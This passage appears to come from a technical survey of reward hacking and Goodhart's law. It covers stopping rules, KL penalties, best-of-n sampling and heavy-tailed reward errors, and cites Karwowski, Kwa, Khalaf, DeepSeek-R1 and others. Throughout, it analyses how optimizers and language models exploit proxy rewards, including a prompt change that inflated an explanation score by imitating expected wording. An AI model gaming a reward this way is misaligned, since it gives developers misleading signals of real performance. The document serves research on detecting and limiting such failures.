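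It is difficult to estimate q and how it changes with more training or computing power. For best-of-n sampling, we can calculate q from the starting probabilities and the proxy scores, and results for KL-limited optimizers bound similar quantities. For a network trained by gradient descent, q also depends on exploration and inductive bias. Counting exploits can't replace this estimate, because the number of possible exploits doesn't determine how likely the learner is to use one.

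## Whether true performance falls before the optimum, and whether stopping early prevents it

If a learner never reaches the highest possible proxy score, theorems about that score are relevant to it only if the harm starts at lower scores. Philosophers of physics have studied a similar problem, because physicists often describe large finite systems using infinite ones.

### Limits and limiting systems

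In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) distinguishes the value a property approaches from the value it has in the limiting system. For example, a sphere of radius 1 can be stretched into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule gets longer, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good stand-in for a long capsule.

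If the sphere is instead stretched into an ellipsoid, the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but the limiting shape is still the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to predict the ratio of a very long ellipsoid would therefore give an answer about 15 percent too low, and lengthening the ellipsoid wouldn't remove the error. There may also be no limiting system. As a sphere grows, its ratio approaches zero, but an infinitely large sphere is impossible because no point can be infinitely far from its centre.

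Suppose options are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and option n has a proxy score of 1 − 1/n and a true value of 1. One further option has a proxy score of exactly 1 and a true value of 0. A perfect optimizer chooses that option and gets a true value of 0. A learner that works its way up the numbered options gets as close to the maximum score as we like, while its true value stays at 1. If we remove the extra option, no option has the highest score, so a theorem about the argmax doesn't apply.

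In a finite environment, if a single policy has the highest proxy score, policies whose scores approach the maximum must also approach that policy, and their true value approaches that policy's true value, as with the capsule. If several policies tie for the highest score, the learner's true value depends on which of them it approaches.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unlimited losses holds without a final state, but the main result of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies only to the policy that scores highest. Fraser attributes to Norton and others the view that infinite systems are useful in physics because of features they share with large finite ones. By that standard, a perfect optimizer is a good model of a learner only for effects that appear before optimization reaches the maximum.

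### A path through four attributes

Even when the limit is well behaved, a learner can score very close to the maximum and still get a very different result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a numerical example of a recommendation system whose proxy rewards revenue and engagement but omits diversity and well-being. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero.

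The best true utility available at each proxy score lies along the path

s = 7.07 · (sin a, sin a, cos a, cos a),

where the angle a rises from 0 to 90 degrees. The proxy score is 14.14 · sin a, and true utility is 14.14 · (sin a + cos a).

| Share of maximum proxy score | True utility | Change in true utility per extra unit of proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.1 | +1.0 |
| 71% | 20.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 18.9 | −1.1 |
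| 99% | 16.0 | −6.0 |
| 99.9% | 14.8 | −21 |
| 100% | 14.1 | falls without limit |

True utility starts to fall at 71 percent of the maximum proxy score, so a learner can do harm well before it reaches the optimum. But at 99 percent, about a third of the total fall is still to come. If the proxy score is a small fraction ε short of its maximum, diversity and well-being are at about √(2ε) of their highest level on the path, so a shortfall of 1 percent leaves them at 14 percent of that level. A prediction based on the optimum would be right about the direction of change but would overstate the loss for a learner that stops just short of it.

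The path is also a best case, because a wasteful system could reach 99 percent of the maximum score with no diversity or well-being, which would give a true utility of 14.0.

The net effect depends on the starting point, as in Neth's two-attribute example. From a = 0, true utility ends where it began, but from a = 20 degrees, it starts at 18.1 and ends 4 points lower.

### How often true reward falls in small environments

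Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this kind of fall happens. They weakened a perfect optimizer in two ways. One was the Boltzmann method, with its parameter α. The other searched for the policy that maximizes proxy reward plus α times the entropy (randomness) of its action choices. Optimization pressure is λ = e^(−α), which rises towards 1 as α shrinks towards 0.

Both methods compute the policy with full knowledge of the environment, so the agents don't have to explore or learn from limited data. They are bounded only in how firmly they favour the best actions, and the experiment therefore tests just one kind of boundedness.

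Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in grids, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true objective, and mixed it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. This gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased.

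When true performance fell, large falls were much rarer than small ones. Worse proxies led to larger falls, which tended to start at lower pressure. Falls were also larger for agents that gave more weight to distant rewards. The number of states made no measurable difference, which Karwowski and colleagues take as a reason to expect the same problem in larger, more realistic environments.

These results show that true reward can fall before the optimum even when nobody designed the environment to make that happen. But the 19.3 percent figure depends on how the experimenters chose the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems. Commenting on an online summary by Karwowski and colleagues, Turner called choosing reward functions uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption". Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular,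 whereas designers choose proxies that seem to track the goal.

### Why true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall with geometry. If we plot each policy by its visit counts, the policies of a finite environment fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the angle θ between the directions of the proxy and the true objective measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

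An optimizer that starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest will first travel straight along the proxy's direction. True value rises during this stage as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the optimizer hits a wall and has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower true value. Each further wall turns the optimizer further from the proxy's direction, so more optimization pressure makes a fall in true value more likely.

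Each wall has a critical angle, which is the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the wall. If θ is smaller than this angle, moving along the wall still raises true value, but if θ is larger, true value may fall, depending on the direction of the true objective. This explains why many imperfect proxies in the experiments did no harm even at full optimization pressure.

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this kind of path. That is doubtful for language models, and one commenter on their summary thought reinforcement learning on such models was probably extremely different. For the three-response chatbot, the steepest path through its visit counts raises the probability of the exploit C faster than that of A, because C has the higher score. Policy-gradient training and best-of-n sampling both start by raising A more, because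 the chatbot rarely produces C. The geometry shows how true value can start to fall, but it doesn't predict when this will happen for a learner that takes a different path.

### A rule for when to stop

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ, and the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The true objective's direction could then be as much as φ + θ away from the step. If this sum is more than 90 degrees, the step might reduce true value. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

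[Ĵ(πᵢ₊₁) − Ĵ(πᵢ)] / |Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ| < sin θ · |R̂|.

The left side is the gain in proxy value per unit of distance, where Fᵢ is the list of visit counts for πᵢ. On the right, |R̂| is the gain per unit of distance for a step straight along the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the rate of gain never increases along the path, this rule picks the policy that has the best worst-case true value of any on the path, across all true objectives within θ of the proxy.

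The rule also works in the four-attribute example, because both objectives are linear and the possible states form a convex set. The angle θ between the objectives is 45 degrees, and the proxy's rate of gain is cos a times its maximum, so the rule stops at a = 45 degrees, where true utility peaks at 20. If the developers wrongly believed that θ was at most 10 degrees, the system would continue past the peak to a = 80 degrees, and true utility would fall to 16.4. If they assumed a limit of 80 degrees, it would stop at a = 10 degrees, before reaching the peak, also with a utility of 16.4.

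The rule finds the exact peak here because the true objective leans directly away from the path. Usually it doesn't, and the rule stops too soon. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and a wall forces the optimizer to move at 70 degrees to the proxy's direction. If the true objective leans directly away from the path, each unit of movement changes true value by cos 100°, a loss of 0.17. If it leans directly towards the path, the change is cos 40°, a gain of 0.77. The rule can't distinguish these cases using the proxy, so it has to stop in both.

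### What the rule costs

With a correct value of θ, the rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it also gave up a lot of true reward. The mean loss ranged from about 10 percent in the randomly generated environments to about 44 percent in the cliff environment. Losses also varied widely between runs. Half the runs in the randomly generated environments lost almost nothing, while a quarter of those in the cliff environment lost more than 71 percent.

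In runs where true performance fell, stopping early helped only when the fall was large. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to these runs. On that line, the stopping rule loses about 39 percent when the fall is tiny, and neither gains nor loses when the fall is about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The line explains less than a quarter of the variation. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the rule is most suitable where avoiding a fall matters more than performing well.

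They also give a regret bound, a limit on how far the result can be from the best possible policy. For reward vectors of length 1,

J(best) − J(πₙ) ≤ D − |Fₙ − F₀| · cos θ,

where D is the greatest distance between the visit counts of any two policies. D stands for the most that anyone could gain, and the other term stands for the gain so far. The bound can be very loose, since their estimate allows D to be as large as 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 for a discount factor of 0.9. The proof also counts every unit of distance as a gain of cos θ. This is correct until the path reaches its first wall, but movement along a wall can gain less or even reduce true value. The bound is therefore reliable only for runs that stop at the first wall.

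The rule looks more promising as a way to decide when to ask for more information. When it signals a stop, the developers could get a better measure of the true objective, reduce θ and continue. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process ends at the true optimum if repeated requests can reduce θ to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result in their resource model. At each stage, their robot trades off only the attributes that currently add the most and the least utility per unit of resource, and holds the others fixed. If people keep updating which attributes those are, the process converges on the best possible state.

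### An angle that ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal

The rule's weakness is that it needs a correct upper bound on the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than the bound, the final policy can be as bad as one from unrestricted optimization. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the angle from how they built the proxy, or from expert judgements of true performance.

In a comment on the online summary, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. His example is a British reward for dead snakes. The payments encouraged people to kill snakes until some began to farm them, after which the measure no longer reflected the goal at all. A small θ requires the proxy and the true objective to be broadly similar everywhere, and in such cases they are not.

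One of the researchers replied that their angle weights all states and actions equally, including those that almost never occur. Two objectives can therefore agree on everyday behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. This answers the mathematical objection but worsens the practical problem, because developers mostly observe everyday behaviour.

The three-response chatbot is an extreme case of this problem. Responses A and B make up 98 percent of its initial output, and the angle between proxy score and true quality is zero on those two alone. A developer who measured only A and B would set θ to zero, and the rule would let optimization continue until it reached C. With C included and all three responses weighted equally, the angle is exactly 90 degrees.

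Knowing the correct angle would not help much either. Steepest ascent would continue until B had disappeared, leaving A at 69 percent and C at 31 percent, and the rule would then stop it. True quality would be 0.743, the same as at the start. Stopping there avoids a fall to 0.4, but best-of-4 sampling reaches 0.844 from the same starting policy.

Another commenter suspected that the rule would usually stop too early to be useful. In a Mario game that rewards moving right, early training makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, and later training teaches him to jump over it. If the true objective might be to fall into pits, the rule has to stop before Mario clears the first one. A reply pointed out that a bound on θ excludes objectives this opposed to the proxy, but that again depends on knowing the bound.

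### Why some pressure can beat both none and the maximum

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* limits optimization with a KL penalty instead of an angle. Its authors, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, start from P₀, an even mixture of the best policies that an agent could choose without any information about the environment or the true objective. The agent then chooses the mixture P that maximizes

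λ · (average proxy value under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

The solution gives each policy a probability proportional to P₀(π) · exp(λ · Ĵ(π)). A larger λ means more optimization pressure.

Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, states that even a tiny amount of information about the true objective is enough for some improvement. For any K > 0, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information and a λ > 0 for which the agent does better on average than P₀. The theorem requires only that some starting policies may turn out better than others.

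As the pressure λ rises from zero, true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy value and true value under the starting mixture. If policies with higher proxy values also tend to have higher true values in that mixture, a small enough amount of pressure raises true value.

The chatbot's starting policy meets this condition. The correlation between proxy score and true quality is 0.88 when each response is weighted by how often the policy gives it, although it is zero when all three responses count equally. If we apply the formula to individual responses, true quality rises from 0.743 at λ = 0 to 0.862 at λ = 28, is back to 0.743 at λ = 121, and then falls towards 0.4.

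The paper's earlier theorem, not Theorem 3, shows that maximum pressure can be harmful. Under that theorem, a perfect optimizer falls below a safety threshold if the proxy contains too little information. The threshold is no higher than the performance of P₀, so under the assumptions of both theorems, optimizing the same proxy can improve on P₀ under some pressure and be catastrophic at the maximum.

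The two results don't always describe points on a single curve. The KL penalty prevents the agent from using any policy outside the starting mixture, however large λ is. Raising λ therefore leads to the perfect optimizer's policy only if the starting mixture includes that policy. The mixture does include it when all policies look equally good in advance, which the authors expect to be common.

Goldilocks' Law shows that a suitable proxy exists, but it doesn't establish whether a particular proxy is suitable or give the right λ for it. If the covariance is negative, even the lightest pressure does harm.

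### Finding the peak

With best-of-n sampling, true performance can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The paper's Theorem 1 states that the curve has at most one turning point, which would make the best stopping point easier to find.

The theorem also requires that average true quality have at most one turning point as the proxy score increases. Suppose the chatbot has another response, D, that turns up once in 10,000 draws, with a proxy score of 0.65 and a true quality of 0.95. True quality then rises for the first few draws and falls to about 0.42 after a few hundred, when the chatbot usually returns C. With 100,000 draws the chatbot nearly always returns D and quality reaches 0.95, which a developer who stopped at the first peak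 would miss.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a related case in which stopping early can do harm. If correct answers score lower on average than incorrect ones but their scores vary more, performance can dip and then recover, because the very highest scores come from correct answers. Such cases were rare in the paper's tests. When its method stopped only if the two groups' average scores differed by at least 1.0, the potentially harmful cases fell to 0.4 percent of problems, and the method could still stop 57 percent of the possible hacking cases.

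Even when true reward has a single peak, the proxy alone may not show where it is. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a toy model in which training raises a number x. The proxy is 1 − e^(−x), and the true reward is the proxy minus c·x. With c = 0.15, true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Stopping when a noisy measurement of true reward no longer improved gave an average true reward of 0.560. Applying the same rule to the proxy stopped training about ten steps later, but the true reward was still 0.547.

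Stopping when the proxy leveled off did well here only because that happened soon after the true peak. If c is 0.45, the true reward peaks at about 0.19 at step 2. The proxy's curve is unchanged, so the same rule would still stop training at around step 19. By then the true reward would be about −0.18, which is worse than no training.

Practical methods therefore rely on a separate measurement. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, chooses the number of draws using a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that ends a training job after a set number of consecutive falls in a separate evaluation score. It keeps the best version, from just before the falls began.

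A separate evaluation can show when to stop only if it detects errors the proxy misses. Otherwise, both scores will keep rising. True performance also may not fall at all. Wahi reports that one change to a prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by imitating the expected wording, while the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Reasons to keep training

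Developers stop early when they distrust a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used rewards from models of human preferences only in the final 400, because it had found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

That last stage still raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 62.1 to 87.6 percent. The stage also included other training data and rewards, so we can't credit the whole gain to the preference models. But the result fits the pattern in which moderate optimization of an imperfect proxy is better than none.

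DeepSeek had good reason to train for longer on mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers. R1-Zero, an earlier model that learned from rule-based rewards, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a difficult mathematics competition during training. A developer who had stopped near the start out of general caution would have missed most of that improvement.

Early stopping is a limited defence because developers use it when they already suspect the reward is flawed. They train longest on the rewards they trust, so an unnoticed flaw in one of those rewards, such as tests that a program can pass without solving the problem, will come under the most optimization pressure.

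## How far limited search reaches into a proxy's errors

How much search it takes to find an unnoticed flaw depends on how rare the flaw is and on what else scores well. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest method to study, because its search budget is just the number of draws and many results about it are exact.

### What n draws can reach

Suppose we rank all the responses a starting policy could give, using their proxy scores, and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest-scoring of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its position has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that with 64 draws, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1 percent about half the time.

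If we average the logarithm of that density over the possible winners, we get

log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This limit is 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 1,000 and 12.8 nats at n = 1,000,000, so drawing a thousand times as many samples raises it by only 6.9 nats.

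Suppose that one response in a million is an exploit with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n returns it whenever it appears among the draws, which has probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This is 0.1 percent for 1,000 draws and 63 percent for a million. But a policy that can move probability to any response could return the same exploit 48 percent of the time at a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats. A limit on KL divergence restricts how much probability a policy moves, but unlike a limit on draws, it doesn't restrict how rare the behaviour receiving that probability can be.

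Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy is flawed only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, the flaw can change the average true value of the winner among n samples by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of true values. The effect therefore stays small until n approaches 1/δ.

### Two errors with the same correlation

Errors can also affect every response a little, as in the earlier search example. True value and an independent error both followed standard normal distributions there, so on average half of any high score was error. With 1,000 draws, the winner's score averages 4.58, of which 2.29 is true value. More draws always raise the winner's average true value, but by less and less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the highest of n standard normal numbers averages at most √(2 log n), which keeps the winner's average true value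 below √(log n). Doubling that average from 2.29 would take more than ten billion draws.

Let's replace the normal error with one whose density is 2/(π(1 + x²)²), a rescaled Student's t-distribution. It also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between proxy and true value is still 0.71. The results are very different:

| Draws | Limit on KL divergence | True value of winner, normal error | True value of winner, t-distributed error |
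|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With the second kind of error, true value peaks at about 1.3 after roughly 45 draws. After a million draws, the gain is almost gone, even though the selected draw's proxy score averages about 81. A developer who knew only the correlation or tested only ten draws would have no warning of this decline.

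The difference comes from how quickly large errors become rare. A normal error above 11 is about 40,000 times rarer than one above 10, so a very high score is easier to reach when the true value is also high. A t-distributed error above 11 is only about a quarter less common than one above 10. With t-distributed errors, the highest scores therefore come almost entirely from single enormous errors, and the true values behind them are ordinary.

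A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. This means the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. The t-distribution and all power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

### Huge proxy scores at almost no distance

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows in Theorem 1 that a KL penalty can't protect a system from an imperfect reward if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. For any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε from the starting policy.

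The proof uses a policy that makes rewards above a chosen threshold slightly more common. With the t-distributed error, a policy that scores above 1,000 on one response in 150 raises its average proxy score by about 10, at a KL divergence of 0.11. With a threshold of a million, one response in 150,000 gives the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0002. The policy's other responses hardly change, so its average true value stays the same. Theorem 3 extends this to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

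Light tails rule this out, because a limited KL divergence then allows only a limited average reward (Theorem 2). If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value as far as we like (Theorem 4). In the normal example, the best policy within d nats of the start has an average true value of √d. At 5.9 nats, this is 2.43, slightly more than the 2.29 from best-of-1,000.

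Theorem 1 is about which policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome of training depends on its dynamics, and that reward and KL divergence may well rise together. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. Once reward is large, they argue, the policy can make its rare exploits more extreme and keep KL divergence fixed by lowering the quality of its ordinary outputs.

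A learner would also have to find those responses. Under the starting policy, a score above a million in the t-distributed example has a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁹, so a sampler would need around 5 × 10¹⁸ draws to see one. The theorem shows that a KL penalty would not stop a learner from using such a response, but gives no reason to expect the learner to find one.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if extreme rewards become rare at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), which is heavy-tailed for θ below 1, the average proxy reward of the best-of-n winner grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). The bound doesn't cover power laws, including the t-distribution above. The paper concludes that best-of-n escapes the severe form of the problem. That is true of the proxy score, but slow growth in the score doesn't protect the true value.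 Gui and colleagues prove that when errors have tails of exactly the form e^(−x^θ) with θ below 1, and true values are bounded, the winner's true value eventually falls back to that of a random draw.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but one standard estimate was consistent with light tails.

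Because random samples rarely reach extreme rewards, Kwa and colleagues also ran an optimizer that searches for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence it found was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They take light-tailed rewards as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too.

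This is decent evidence against extreme scores that are easy to reach, but weak evidence against rare ones. A sample of 30,000 has only a 3 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit, and the optimizer explored a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Gao and colleagues also measured declines in true quality with more optimization, which should not happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

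### Benign, weak and strong

Maier and colleagues relied on tail theorems from two papers that classify these outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options tends to zero as selection gets stricter, and strong if it becomes negative.

A correlation near zero can be harmless, however. In the normal case it tends to zero, but the true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore call this case benign and redefine the other two by what happens to the average true value. Under their definitions, the law is weak if that average stays below its maximum and strong if it falls to its minimum. The same case can have different labels in the two papers:

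| True value and error | Average true value as selection increases | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform true value, independent exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform true value, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential true value, power-law error that is larger when true value is low | Falls to the minimum | Not covered | Strong |

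A heavy-tailed independent error can make an entire search useless, but in the limit none of the independent cases in the table does worse on average than choosing an option at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and true value is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do harm. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half of the options, and safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is often far too cautious. Under it, no selection is safe in the t-distributed example, although true value rises for the first 45 draws or so. In one of their examples, with power laws for both true value and error, selection starts to do harm only at about the top one in four million options.

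### Errors that depend on the true value

Search can do worse than chance if the largest errors belong to the worst options. Arbital's example of ten actions has this structure because its estimates are much noisier for the bad actions.

If true value and error are jointly normal, dependence has a simple effect. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that among options scoring above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

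m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This is positive whenever a is larger than b, so the result remains benign. It can be negative if the error varies more than the true value and the two are strongly negatively correlated. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, raising the threshold by one point lowers the true value by a quarter of a point. But then the proxy is also negatively correlated with the true value from the start, so ordinary testing would reveal the problem.

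Joint normality is a strong assumption, and weaker ones are not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a true value that follows a standard normal distribution and an error that is normal with variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, so the proxy looks unbiased. But very high scores come almost entirely from the band between −1 and 1, because a large error there is much more likely than an extreme true value outside it. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as 0. It is actually 1, since the highest scores come mostly from true values near the top of the band. The gain is still limited, as they argue, whereas with independent normal errors it would have had no limit.

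Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true values. If the error is normal and its variance depends on the true value, the winner's true value approaches the level with the noisiest scores as the number of draws grows. In one group of six simulations, the noise was largest for the worst options. The winner's true value rose and then fell within 512 draws in four of them, and in the worst case the winner ended up worse than a random choice. One of the failing proxies still ranked pairs of options correctly 83 percent of the time.

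With heavy tails, dependence between the error and the true value can reverse the usual advice to prefer lighter-tailed errors. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's last case, true value falls to its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. The shape of the tail matters less there than the link between large errors and low true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the error's tail is thickest where the true value is lowest. The average true value then falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value.

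They also simulate a recommender that incorrectly estimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 random settings, the proxy and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best available was 56,539. In this toy model, a finite search was enough to produce that gap.

### The shape of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves for best-of-n. The shape depends on how true quality varies across the proxy's ranking. They call the curve that rises and then falls "reward hacking" and the one that falls and then rises "reward grokking". Their Corollary 3 predicts the shape from how true quality changes with proxy score at the two ends of the ranking. If true quality rises with proxy score at the very bottom and falls at the very top, the curve should rise and then fall.

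The slope at the top of the ranking determines what happens after very many draws, but the slope at the bottom is less useful because even one draw rarely lands there. Suppose true quality climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then declines steadily to 0. The corollary predicts that average quality will rise and then fall with more draws, but it is 0.50 for one draw and 0.37 for two. The mathematical peak lies at less than one draw, so a real user would see only the decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* shows that, when answers are either right or wrong, a second draw helps exactly when the proxy scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time.

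Gui and colleagues derive an exact formula. If Q(u) is the average true value at position u in the ranking, the winner's average true value is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

So the curve for V(n) can have no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more draws never lower V(n). If Q falls only near the top, V(n) starts to fall once n is large enough for winners to come from there. This allows more shapes than the four. In numerical work with a log-normal error, for instance, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that true value rose, fell and rose again as they selected more strictly. They were unsure how reliable this result was. The second rise can't last, because Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that a log-normal error eventually brings the true value back to the unselected average.

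Small flaws in a proxy's highest scores can matter even at ordinary sample sizes. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that was accurate except among the top-scoring 5 percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about 50 draws, a softened version of best-of-n that sometimes passes over the top-scoring response achieved about 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n.

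Gui and colleagues then looked for such flaws in 13 trained reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses, as ranked by the reward model, was less accurate than the average response. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two draws and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three other models did best with a single random response and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32 draws.

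One of those three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the model whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Light tails evidently don't protect a proxy whose highest-scoring answers are wrong. But 59 of the 65 combinations didn't have this flaw, so failure within 32 draws was the exception.

### Why distance does not rank vulnerability

Wahi uses an example with three responses to show that an optimization method isn't necessarily safer because it stays closer to the starting policy. The starting policy gives each response a third of the time. All three are truly worth 0, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One method can move the probabilities to 70, 15 and 15 percent, a KL divergence of 0.28. Another can move them only to 33, 40 and 27 percent, a divergence of 0.013. The second method has the larger gap between proxy and true value,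 0.40 compared with 0.15, because it makes the wrongly scored response more likely.

His five-response example shows the same thing for best-of-n. The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. With a proxy that overrates two rare responses, true reward rises to 0.68 at eight draws, where the KL divergence is 1.1, and doesn't fall below its starting level until about 100 draws. With a proxy that overrates the most common response, which is worthless, two draws cut true reward to 0.18, even though the KL divergence is only 0.17.

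The distance moved from the start limits the damage. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving a KL divergence of d nats from the start can change the average error by at most M·√(d/2). The change can never exceed M anyway, so this bound is informative only below 2 nats. Combined with the limit on KL divergence for best-of-n, the bound is useful only up to 19 draws.

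Distance alone does not give a valid ranking of methods. Wahi proves that if one method can reach every policy that another can, its largest possible gap between proxy and true value is at least as large. But this result concerns the worst policy available, which a search with a larger range may still fail to find.

### Results for a finite number of draws

The formula for V(n), the limit on KL divergence and the limit on the effect of a rare flaw hold for every n. So does a lower bound by Huang and colleagues, which Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, restate. It covers any method that samples responses from a starting policy π₀ and scores them with a proxy. Let ε be the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error on those samples. In the worst case, the method falls short of a comparison policy π\* by at least

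¼ · ε · √C,

where C is the average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over responses from π\*. If π\* always gives a good response that π₀ gives 1 percent of the time, C is 100, and an error of 0.05 means a shortfall of at least 0.125. More draws can't remove it, because the proxy doesn't contain enough information to identify the good response reliably.

Plain best-of-n can do much worse than this as n grows. Jain and colleagues add random noise to the scores before choosing the winner, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the proxy. With many draws, this noisy selection approaches the best policy under a KL penalty, and if the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the winner's average error levels off. In their experiments, the noisy versions did not get worse with more draws, unlike plain best-of-n.

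The tail theorems, by contrast, describe what happens as n or the threshold grows without limit, and the wait can be extremely long. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* considers correct and incorrect answers whose scores are both normal. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n eventually almost always returns an incorrect answer. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

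n\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, n\* is about 7. At 1.25 it is about 3,000, and at 1.1 it is about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem about the limit is equally true in all three cases, but in the last one no real search would ever reach the decline.

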